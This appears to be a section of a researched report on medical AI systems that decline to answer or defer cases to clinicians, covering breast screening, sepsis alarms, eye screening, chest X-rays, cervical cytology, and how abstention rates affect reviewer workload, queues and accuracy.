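A program that keeps one reader on low-scoring exams uses that reader's time to check the AI, and the check is less useful if the AI's score influences the reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that women with cancer were healthy. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers. In MASAI, every radiologist who read a low-scoring exam alone could see its score. The number of interval cancers suggests that this did no great harm overall, but finding more cancers among high-scoring exams could have hidden a drop in detection among low-scoring ones.

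PRAIM may show the same effect. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 exams that the AI had rated the same way, or 0.23 per 1,000. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The tags may have made radiologists less attentive, but radiologists may also have moved suspicious exams to the old software, and with so few cancers the gap could be due to chance. Even 36 missed cancers would be far fewer than the 204 found through alerts.

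Results from the Capital Region of Denmark, where one radiologist still reads each low-risk exam, give another estimate of what that reading achieves. Vejborg reports that radiologists there recalled 215 women with low-risk exams and found 14 cancers among them.

| | PRAIM, AI group | Capital Region of Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring exams | 154,891 | 53,438 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 215 |
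| Cancers found | 20 | 14 |
| Exams per cancer found | about 7,700 | about 3,800 |
| Recalls per cancer found | 95 | 15 |

Whether these readings do more good than harm depends on how readily radiologists recall women. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false positive. Finding 20 cancers in the German exams would then offset 400 false positives, but the reading produced 1,885, so it did more harm than good. In Denmark, finding 14 cancers would offset 280 false positives, and the reading produced 201, so it did more good than harm, not counting the radiologists' time. At one minute per exam, the Danish radiologists needed about 64 hours to find each cancer.

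These figures also depend on which images the AI can use. The German system uses a woman's earlier images when they are available, but the Danish system could not. An AI that compares exams could leave fewer cancers for the radiologist to find among the exams it scores as low risk.

### No program seems to leave exams unread

As of early December 2026, no screening program appears to routinely let AI clear women without a radiologist. According to DenseBreast-info, an educational website, a radiologist always makes the final reading, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. ecancer quotes Jessie Gommers, first author on MASAI's interval-cancer results, as saying the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI, since the procedure still requires at least one radiologist.

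The European Society of Breast Imaging is similarly cautious. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) published its recommendations in *ESR Essentials* in August 2025, before MASAI's interval-cancer results came out. They consider AI likely to benefit mammography screening and able to replace one of two readers, at least in part. But they say it should remain an optional aid, radiologists should be free to overrule it, and any program that introduces it must monitor the results closely. One reason they give is the lack of evidence on long-term outcomes, some of which MASAI has since provided. PRAIM's follow-up does not seem to have appeared yet, and Vejborg's February 2026 presentation lists interval cancers as the next topic to study in Denmark.

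Britain is now running a trial called EDITH, which began in February 2025, according to The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*. It will include 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether software can replace the second reader, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. With nearly seven times as many women as MASAI, it could measure a change in interval cancers much more precisely, but it will not show what happens when no radiologist reads an exam.

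That matters most in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so clinics can reduce the number of readings only by leaving some exams unread. American clinics may also gain less from AI's help with detection. AuntMinnie reports that Ambinder and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI assistance for radiologists who read alone. To find out whether leaving exams unread is safe, researchers would have to randomly assign women to have low-scoring exams either read or left unread, and then count the interval cancers in both groups.

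## Systems in daily use elsewhere in medicine

Breast screening programs still have a radiologist look at every mammogram, but at least one clinic lets AI report chest X-rays that no radiologist reads. Hospitals and clinics have used systems that withhold an answer, such as a sepsis alarm that makes no prediction for patients unlike those in its training data and an eye-screening system that rejects poor-quality photographs. Most studies of these systems, including one that counted deaths, compare care with and without the system, so it is hard to tell how much declining to answer contributed to the results.

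### A sepsis alarm that can answer "indeterminate"

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment works better, so many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible cases. Many of the alerts are false, and staff who get too many may stop responding.

COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, estimates each patient's risk every hour from 40 items such as temperature, blood tests and age. It aims to raise the alarm 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect an infection. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe a check for unfamiliar patients that runs before the risk estimate:

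1. The developers choose two reference sets from past records, one of hours with sepsis and one of hours without. They leave out hours with too many missing measurements and hours on which the model did badly.
2. Each hour, COMPOSER condenses the new patient's data into a short list of numbers and measures how closely it resembles each set.
3. It calculates what share of the cases in each set are at least as unusual as the new patient. If a set has 1,000 cases and 30 of them are that unusual, the share is 3%.
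4. If the share is 5% or lower for both sets, COMPOSER labels the patient "indeterminate" for that hour and gives no risk. Otherwise it estimates the risk and raises the alarm if the risk is high enough.

The check detects only unfamiliar data, so a patient who resembles many past ones gets an ordinary estimate, even if it falls right at the alarm threshold.

In records of 515,720 patients from two hospital systems, the sepsis prediction model COMPOSER declined to make a prediction for roughly 20% of the hours without sepsis and 8% of the hours with it. In a typical group of patients, only 1.1% of those with sepsis received no prediction during any of their septic hours.

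COMPOSER produced far fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network that used the same measurements. In intensive care at the second hospital, it produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for the simpler network, a drop of 85%. For a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. In the emergency department, the drop was 78%.

These percentages don't measure the effect of abstaining, because the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's other features, such as giving less weight to old measurements. They are also hard to reconcile with the share of intensive-care alarms that were correct, which rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. Removing 85% of false alarms while still catching most sepsis should have raised that share much more. The two measures may count alarms differently.

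The researchers also compared COMPOSER with the commercial alarm the San Diego hospital was using at the time. COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms in intensive care, but in the emergency department the rate was almost the same, at 0.047 per patient-hour compared with 0.050. Its main advantage there was earlier warning, typically 2.1 hours before a doctor ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for the commercial alarm.

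When COMPOSER abstains, the patient receives ordinary care without an alert. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat a patient classed as indeterminate differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating out cases with missing data, since a blood test might resolve those.

#### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

Two San Diego emergency departments began using COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, in December 2022. It sent alerts to nurses, who decided whether to involve a doctor. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the departments began using the model with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

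| | Before COMPOSER | Expected afterwards without it | Actual result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who died in the hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The researchers estimate that 22 more patients survived than would have without the alarm. But the death rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points, or about nine deaths, which could easily be chance. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from a statistical model, which predicted from earlier trends and the patients' condition that deaths would otherwise have risen. That may be correct, but both departments used COMPOSER, so there was no comparison department to test the prediction. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

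The alerts probably did some good. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse responded that they would notify a doctor immediately, which nurses did for more than half of the alerts. But COMPOSER sent alerts only in cases it answered, so this doesn't show whether abstaining helped. Abstaining could have increased the benefit by keeping false alarms rare, so that nurses took the remaining alerts seriously. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and dismissed only 5.9% without a response. Abstaining could also have reduced the benefit, because any patient with sepsis whose data looked unfamiliar would have received no alert.

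The results can't separate these effects. They don't include how often COMPOSER abstained in the two departments, and the version that abstains was used for every patient after the change. The researchers also didn't study patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

#### Sending close calls to a language model

A later version, COMPOSER-LLM, handles borderline risk scores, which the original check does not address. It raises the alarm at once if the score is above 0.75. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, it falls back on a language model, which is available at any hour. The language model reads the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate calculation then ranks the possible diagnoses. The alarm goes off only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds reason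 to suspect a bacterial infection.

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tested this version on stored records and then for six weeks in the two emergency departments (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*).

| | COMPOSER alone, stored records | With language model, stored records | COMPOSER alone, live | With language model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
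| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

Based on the live figures, a 20-bed department would have one false alarm about every six hours instead of every hour and a half, with no loss of sensitivity. This is much more informative than the 2021 result because it compares the same model on the same patients with and without a handover. But it tests the handover of close calls, not the "indeterminate" label.

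When the language model had to identify sepsis from the notes alone, it found only 34.4% of cases. The gain therefore seems to come from giving it the narrower task of finding symptoms and combining its answers with the risk score.

Some of the remaining false alarms may still have been useful. Two clinicians on the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm went off. But the live test included only 139 patients with sepsis, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the alarms, not whether patients recovered.

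### Eye photographs that the system refused

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, according to Fudzilla, a technology news site. Nurses photograph patients' eyes at local clinics and send the images to an ophthalmologist. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the ophthalmologist's result could take up to 10 weeks, while Google's AI could give one in 10 minutes.

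For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. Its developers had set a minimum image quality, and the system rejected any photograph that fell below it. According to Fudzilla, it rejected more than a fifth of the images because nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

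This kind of abstention depends on the quality of the photograph, not the difficulty of the diagnosis. A person may be able to read an image the system refuses, and a nurse may be able to take a better one. Beede and colleagues found that most nurses felt comfortable judging whether any disease was present, although their ability varied.

A refusal could leave the patient worse off. Before the AI was introduced, the ophthalmologist looked at doubtful photographs. Now the patient might have to see the ophthalmologist in person, sometimes at a distant hospital. Suppose the system refuses the photographs of 20 out of 100 patients, and two of those 20 have disease that needs treatment. If all 20 go, 18 make an unnecessary trip. If only half go, about one patient with disease gets no diagnosis, even though the system never gave a wrong answer.

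*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later, larger study, reports on 7,651 patients whom Thai clinics screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was right about vision-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases, and retina specialists also checked every image as a precaution. The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for diabetic retinopathy, swelling in the central retina, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. That total doesn't show how many patients were referred only because the system had refused their photographs. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, lists questions it left open, including whether instant results make patients more likely to keep their referral appointments.

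Abstention is easier on patients where trained graders can look at the same photograph remotely. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes such programs:

- **England:** In an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes, software could replace the first human grader at a reasonable cost. People would still assess every case that the software flagged, along with a random 10% of those it cleared.
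- **Scotland:** A replay of 11 years of screening found that AI could leave about 44% of episodes for people to grade while detecting 96.6% of observable disease.
- **Singapore:** The national program already uses an AI system called SELENA+ as part of a semi-automated process.

The Scottish 44% isn't comparable with the Thai refusal rate, because it includes people whose photographs were clear but showed possible disease. Still, a program with enough remote graders can send them nearly half its cases without asking anyone to travel, while a clinic without enough graders may cause hardship by handing over even a fifth.

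### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, a product of the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes final reports on chest X-rays by itself, but only when it has very high confidence that an image shows nothing abnormal. It leaves every other image to a radiologist, including those it classifies with high confidence as showing disease. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives disagreement among radiologists as one reason for this restriction. ChestLink has European certification for autonomous use. The X-rays it clears no longer appear on the radiologist's worklist, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

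Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can handle 15% to 40% of a hospital's daily chest X-ray reporting, so it would abstain on the other 60% to 85%. Before switching it on, the company runs it on the hospital's past images and reports to see how many it could have cleared. At Šeškinės Poliklinika, a public clinic in Lithuania that takes more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month, ChestLink writes the reports for up to 80% of the routine healthy ones (Oxipit, 2025). That figure is higher partly because it excludes X-rays that show disease.

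Use may spread now that Sectra, a medical imaging company, owns the product (AuntMinnie, *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*). But not every customer wants autonomous reports. The German Medical Institute in Cyprus chose a version that pre-fills reports for radiologists (AuntMinnieEurope, *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI*).

In Britain, AI cannot legally report X-rays on its own because radiation rules require a human to sign off on each report, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They would like the rules to change once there are agreed safety standards, because some 330,000 X-rays in the country have waited more than 30 days for a report. Patients may be harder to persuade, since in a survey the paper cites, 80% of people supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported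 letting it work autonomously.

#### How many errors to expect

Oxipit claims a sensitivity of more than 99.9% in independent validations. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99%, in which AI cleared between 28% and 67% of the normal X-rays. If 4,000 of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, an AI with 99% sensitivity would wrongly clear 40 of them, and one with 99.9% sensitivity would wrongly clear four. In both cases, radiologists would have between about 1,700 and 4,100 fewer X-rays to read.

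Radiologists also miss findings. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, AI compared 25,104 X-rays with the radiologists' reports, and another radiologist reviewed every disagreement. The reports had left out clinically relevant findings in 47 cases, or about 19 per 10,000. The true number is probably higher, because the review couldn't catch findings that both the radiologist and the AI had missed.

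An AI error rate of four or 40 per 10,000 doesn't show whether the AI is safer or more dangerous than radiologists, who made 19. The AI's errors can include missing harmless abnormalities, such as an old scar, while the radiologists' 19 include only findings that mattered. Radiologists also made those 19 errors across all X-rays, and they may make very few on the apparently normal ones that an AI would clear. A fair test would compare the AI's errors with radiologists' errors on the same cleared X-rays.

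The results also depend on what counts as normal. Nash and colleagues point out that some studies treat any long-standing change as abnormal, while others count X-rays with minor findings as normal. A looser definition lets the AI clear more X-rays but may hide changes that matter for a particular patient. Even a correct "normal" result can be falsely reassuring. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan, but an AI given only the image has no information about the patient's smoking or symptoms.

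Errors are also harder to find after the change. Hospitals usually discover a radiologist's mistakes when a colleague looks at the images again, but nobody has looked at the cleared X-rays. Nash and colleagues therefore propose that radiologists read a random sample of them.

### Cervical smears marked "no further review"

Cervical screening is a much older example of selective automation, with better evidence. A screener examines cells from the cervix under a microscope to find changes that could become cancer. A machine called FocalPoint ranks the slides by how likely they are to be abnormal. It marks up to a quarter of them "no further review", so the laboratory can file them unread. On the rest, it shows the screener the most suspicious areas.

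The British MAVARIC trial (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested this system and another, ThinPrep, between 2006 and 2009. It randomly assigned 72,837 samples either to ordinary reading by hand alone or to two readings, one by hand and one with a machine's help. When the two readings differed, the more serious one determined the woman's care, so no woman's care depended on the machine alone.

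FocalPoint marked 4,569 of 20,882 slides (21.9%) "no further review". The women those slides came from had 10 of the group's 321 serious lesions (3.1%), meaning moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer. Among routine screening samples, the machine would have cleared the slides for only two of 222 serious lesions (0.9%).

The other eight came from non-routine samples, such as repeat tests and samples from specialist clinics. A cleared slide from this group was about 18 times as likely to contain a serious lesion as a cleared routine slide. The machine's confidence was the same for both, so a laboratory would be wise to use "no further review" only for routine samples.

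#### What if the machine had cleared more slides?

FocalPoint sorted the remaining slides into five groups of similar size, from least to most suspicious. The trial's counts therefore show what would have happened if the machine had abstained less often. For routine samples, the results are:

| Slides cleared unread | Share of all slides | Serious lesions missed |
|---|---|---|
| "No further review" only | 22% | 2 of 222 (0.9%) |
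| Plus the least suspicious group | 39% | 11 (5.0%) |
| Plus the next group | 55% | 23 (10.4%) |
| Plus the middle group | 70% | 43 (19.4%) |
| Plus the second most suspicious group | 86% | 70 (31.5%) |

The first step is by far the safest. Raising the share of slides the system decides from 22% to 39% would have increased the number of missed lesions from two to eleven. This is unusually direct evidence that letting a system decline to answer can prevent harm, because the system and the samples are the same in every row and only the abstention rate changes.

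The count of missed lesions is probably too low, because women usually had a biopsy only if at least one reading was abnormal. Lesions that both the machine and the human readers missed are not in the count. The researchers also couldn't retrieve 2,522 of the FocalPoint slides from storage.

Staff briefly looked at the slides marked "no further review", but this check would not have identified any of the four most serious lesions among them. The researchers calculated that leaving these slides unread would save money, and that reading them by hand would be worthwhile only if the health service was willing to pay £2,500 for each additional serious lesion found.

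#### Why the trial still advised against automation

In MAVARIC's main result, readers found 608 serious lesions with the machine's help and 660 by hand, so machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive in relative terms. The full report gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.95 for the ratio of the two sensitivities. The summary by Kitchener and colleagues gives the lower limit as 0.85, but the underlying counts fit 0.89.

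The "no further review" label caused little of this loss. The researchers re-examined 61 cases in which only manual reading had led to the right action. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the screener the abnormal cells, but the screener had misjudged or overlooked them. In the other 15, reviewers saw no abnormality in the areas the machine had selected, and it had marked six of these slides "no further review". Some abnormal cells were at the edge of the picture. Screeners also found the guided work more monotonous than searching a whole slide.

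The machine was therefore good at choosing which slides to clear, but people did worse than usual when they read the remaining slides with its guidance. A laboratory could use the ranking to clear slides and have its staff read the rest by hand. Kitchener and colleagues advised against adopting the guided system but thought this use of "no further review" deserved more consideration.

*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a later study of 0.7 million women, reports that cytologists agreed with more than 99% of the normal results from a newer AI system. This is limited evidence of safety, because most women have normal cells and agreement can't reveal lesions that both the system and the cytologists missed. MAVARIC's comparison with biopsies is stronger evidence, even though it covers far fewer women.

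### The same system without abstention

To measure the effect of declining to answer, researchers would have to compare each system in this section with a version of it that answers every case.

| System | Abstention rate | Fallback | Harm measured | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | About 20% of hours without sepsis and 8% with it, in the 2021 test | Ordinary care without an alert | Deaths and organ damage | The same alarm with risk estimates for "indeterminate" patients |
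| Google's eye screening | More than a fifth of images at the 11 clinics | A specialist, sometimes far away | Wrong gradings, but not needless or missed trips | The same AI grading every photograph |
| ChestLink | 60% to 85% of X-rays, by the maker's estimate | A radiologist | Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared | The same AI reporting every X-ray |
| FocalPoint | 78% of slides | A human screener | Serious lesions on cleared slides | The machine clearing or flagging every slide, which its ranking partly supplies |

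Hospitals can make part of this comparison without risk to patients. COMPOSER could calculate a hidden score for each indeterminate patient, and researchers could later count how many correct and false alarms those scores would have triggered. In the larger Thai study, specialists looked at every image, so their findings could show how many patients whose photographs were refused had disease. Neither method would show how behavior changes, such as whether nurses would ignore more alerts if the alarm went off more often.

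Testing that would require randomly assigning some departments or weeks to a version that never abstains. Such an experiment could realistically measure the effect on false alarms and the time to antibiotics, but probably not on deaths. If abstaining lowered the death rate from sepsis from 10% to 9.5%, researchers would need about 55,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate the two San Diego departments saw such patients, that would take about 38 years.

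It is more useful to compare ChestLink and FocalPoint with people reading the cleared cases than with a version that answers every case, because nobody proposes to dismiss all the radiologists or screeners. Random checks allow this comparison, but they take a long time when errors are rare. If radiologists read 300 cleared X-rays and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would need to read about 3,000 without finding an error. Suppose half of the Lithuanian clinic's monthly X-rays are healthy and ChestLink clears 80% of those. If radiologists checked a tenth of the cleared ones, they would need more than two years to reach 3,000. Several clinics with similar equipment and patients could reach that number much sooner by pooling their checks.

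## How the abstention rate affects workload and the quality of review

Every case a model declines takes up a person's time. Studies usually report the share of cases or readings that people are spared, such as the 44% fewer readings in MASAI. This share doesn't measure the time saved, because easy cases take less time than hard ones. Declined cases may also have to wait, and reviewers may work differently when they see only those cases.

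### Cases and hours

In PRAIM, the German screening study, the AI tagged 59.4% of the exams in the AI group as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged exam and 67 seconds on an untagged one. Per 1,000 exams, that is 6.4 hours for the 594 tagged ones and 7.6 hours for the other 406. Leaving the tagged exams unread would therefore save only about 46% of the reading time, although they make up 59.4% of the exams.

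Even the 46% is uncertain. The researchers could measure times only for radiologists who used the AI, and the tag may have made them read faster. If each tagged exam would have taken 50 seconds without the tag, leaving those exams unread would save 52% compared with ordinary reading.

Reading is also only part of a breast radiologist's job. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated how much time Norway would save if AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each screening exam. The country's 16 breast centers read 247,122 exams in 2024. At one minute per reading, this took 6.5 full-time working years, or 9% of the radiologists' total working time. Replacing one reader would save half of that, about 3.3 years.

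The researchers used one minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work. The average they measured was 41 seconds, excluding readings longer than ten minutes, which they assumed had been interrupted. At that speed, the saving would be about 2.2 years. They also assumed that the remaining reader would take as long as before.

Follow-up takes much longer than reading. Hovda and colleagues allow 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for each consensus discussion and an hour for each recalled woman, so one recall takes as long as 60 readings. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra recalls would take 4.6 years, more than the AI had saved. Under the same assumptions, the saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.8%.

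Fewer recalls would save time in the same way. If nobody read the tagged exams, recalls would fall by 15% and consensus conferences by 19%, according to PRAIM's calculation. Based on PRAIM's reading times and the Norwegian times for consensus and recalls, radiologists would save about 12 hours of reading, 4.5 hours of consensus and 6 hours of recall work per 1,000 women, out of a total of 90 hours. That is about 25% of the time they spend on screening, although PRAIM describes this scenario as a 56.7% cut in reading workload. The estimate is rough because follow-up may take German radiologists more or less time than Norwegian ones.

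### How waiting times grow

Suppose a system sees 40 cases an hour and one reviewer can handle 10. Cases arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time to clear a case, including the review itself, is:

average time in hours = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − declined cases per hour)

At a 20% abstention rate, the system declines 8 cases an hour, so a case takes 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes. At 24%, it declines 9.6, and a case takes 1/(10 − 9.6) hours, or two and a half hours.

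| Abstention rate | Declined cases per hour | Average time to clear a case | Average number of cases on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 10 minutes | 0.7 |
| 15% | 6 | 15 minutes | 1.5 |
| 20% | 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 22% | 8.8 | 50 minutes | 7 |
| 24% | 9.6 | 2.5 hours | 24 |
| 25% or more | 10 or more | keeps growing | keeps growing |

At a 24% abstention rate, the reviewer barely has time for every case. When several cases arrive together, a reviewer with room for 0.4 more cases an hour takes five times as long to catch up as one with room for two, and by then more cases have usually piled up. The average waits apply to a queue that has run long enough to settle, which takes many days at 24%. Waits would be shorter in a single shift that starts with an empty list.

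Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, which also accounts for how much review times vary:

average wait before review = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × average review time

Here u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, and v is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. The table assumes v = 1. At a 24% abstention rate, u is 0.96, so a case waits 24 × 6 = 144 minutes before its six-minute review. If every review took exactly six minutes, v would be 0 and the wait would fall to 72 minutes. If a few cases took so long that v was 3, the wait would rise to 288 minutes.

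Declined cases may also take longer than average to review. In PRAIM, radiologists spent about a third more time on exams without a "normal" tag than on exams overall. The reviewer in the example has so little spare time at 24% that the list would never level off if reviews averaged six and a quarter minutes instead of six. A hospital could easily underestimate review time by that much if it measured it on its ordinary mix of patients.

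A cautious threshold can therefore cause harm by delaying review. Raising the abstention rate from 20% to 24% sends 1.6 more patients an hour to a human reviewer, while the eight an hour who would have been referred anyway wait two hours longer. This delay hardly matters for a routine mammogram, but a stroke patient close to the deadline for a clot-dissolving drug could miss it. Reviewing urgent cases first would help if the system can identify them.

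Singh and colleagues' general condition is that the number of cases declined per hour must stay below the number that all the reviewers together can handle. In their tests on 15 datasets, the rule with the lowest reported cost declined 71.9% of cases. At 40 cases an hour, that would require three reviewers, who would be busy 96% of the time. The reported cost of 0.021 per case seems to treat reviews as free. If each review cost only 0.05, the reviews alone would cost 0.036 per case.

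### Deferring within a fixed capacity

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when reviewers have time for only some cases, it is best to defer those with the largest expected saving, up to the number reviewers can take. Each additional review is then expected to save no more than the one before.

The following table shows how this might look. (The numbers are invented.)

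| Cases, from least to most confident | Model's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Errors prevented per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 40% | 15% | 25 |
| Next 10% | 25% | 10% | 15 |
| Next 10% | 15% | 8% | 7 |
| Next 10% | 8% | 6% | 2 |

With 1,000 cases and room for 200 reviews, deferral prevents 40 errors. Room for 100 more would prevent another seven.

Tests show similar diminishing returns. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), models outlined structures in images and deferred the parts where their predictions were uncertain. One method removed 43.2% of the errors when it deferred 10% and 60.7% when it deferred 20%, so the second 10% removed less than half as many errors as the first. The choice of method mattered as much as the share deferred, since the weakest method removed only 14.7% of the errors when it deferred 10%.

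The GEMINI study compared several ways of using AI in breast screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that a simulated workflow cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that double reading had found. A more cautious workflow cut the workload by 37% and missed none.

As in learning to defer, the saving depends on both the AI's confidence and how well the doctor would do on that case, so the least confident answer does not always give the largest saving.

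Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, extend this idea to a team in which each person can take a limited number of cases. Their method has three parts:

1. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right about each case.
2. A second model estimates the same for each expert. It needs only one expert's decision on each past case, so the hospital does not have to ask everyone to judge everything.
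3. A program looks at a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, and finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost that keeps everyone within their limit.

In tests on bank fraud with nine simulated analysts, this method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The analysts' mistakes followed a formula, so the gain for a team of real doctors could be quite different. The method also gives up some accuracy to stay within workload limits, because a case goes to a less suitable person when the best one has no capacity left. A hospital that waits to collect a batch of cases before assigning them adds another delay.

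Alves and colleagues also warn against training the AI mainly on the cases it is expected to answer itself. Such an AI is weakest on the cases meant for experts, and it would have to answer some of those when staff were absent.

Other methods learn while in use. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns what each person is good at while keeping their workload within long-run limits. But a long-run limit could still allow people to be overloaded for an afternoon. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, address this by making the threshold depend on the current backlog. Their system defers a case if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of the extra waiting it would cause.

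For example, suppose that on a single scale the harm from an error counts as 100, the effort of a review as 5, and the delay from adding a case to a short review list as 5. The system then defers whenever the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If the list is so long that the delay from adding a case counts as 25, the threshold falls to 70%. A patient about whom the model is 80% sure would therefore see a doctor when the list is short but not when it is long. That may be the best use of the doctor's time, but the hospital would have to be willing to defend it to the patient.

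The system estimates the model's reliability only from the cases it defers, because nobody checks the others. If that estimate were too high early on, the system would stop deferring cases and the error would never be corrected. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it start by treating the model as unreliable and loosen that assumption as reviews come back. In simulations that included medical exam questions, taking the backlog into account didn't help when experts cleared every case before the next arrived, but helped a great deal when they were slower. The simulated experts were always right, however long the backlog.

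### What happens to reviewers

Real reviewers' accuracy depends on the mix of cases they see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in ordinary work, where cancer was rare, than in the session, where half the cases had it.

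Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found that false alarms also rise when more of the women screened have cancer. Radiologists in the study read the mammograms of 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer, without being told the proportion.

| | Original screening | Study, half with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% |
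| Specificity | 98% | 67% |

The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall patients. But the study's readers were not the original readers and could not see earlier images, which may explain some of the false alarms.

A referral list would rarely contain so many sick patients. In PRAIM's AI group, removing the exams tagged normal would raise the cancer rate from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000, still far below half. A list of only the highest-risk exams would come closer to half. The effect of prevalence may also depend on the task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which participants did not miss rare targets more often, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

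The abstention rate affects what share of the patients sent for review are ill. Suppose 30 of the 100 patients a model is least sure about are ill, but only 5 of the next 100 are. If the model declines to answer for all 200 instead of only the first 100, the share of ill patients on the reviewer's list falls from 30% to 17.5%. If reviewers respond as the radiologists did, they will then miss more of the 30 ill patients in the first group.

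#### Fatigue

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the screening of more than a million women in England by 360 readers. Readers found cancers just as reliably after 200 exams without a 20-minute break as at the start. Their time per exam fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. In an earlier Norwegian study, which the paper discusses, cancer detection fell slightly as sessions went on, and false alarms fell much more.

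The English readers chose their own pace and breaks, which reviewers with a growing list of cases can't always do. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes less reassuring results from other kinds of imaging. In an analysis of 2.9 million examinations, long shifts and high volumes were associated with more major discrepancies between readings. Among trainees on shifts of more than ten hours, major discrepancies rose from 1% of reports to 2% in the last two hours.

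#### What remains conjecture

None of these studies tested reviewers on a list of only the cases an AI had declined. Such a list could be more tiring because it has no easy cases between the hard ones, or less tiring because it is shorter and more varied.

The effect of perceived difficulty is just as uncertain. People might concentrate harder on a case they think is difficult, as Bondi and colleagues suspected their participants did, or they might give up on it sooner. The undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues observed shows that decisions can be worse when people see a deferral message, but it does not show that perceived difficulty was the cause.

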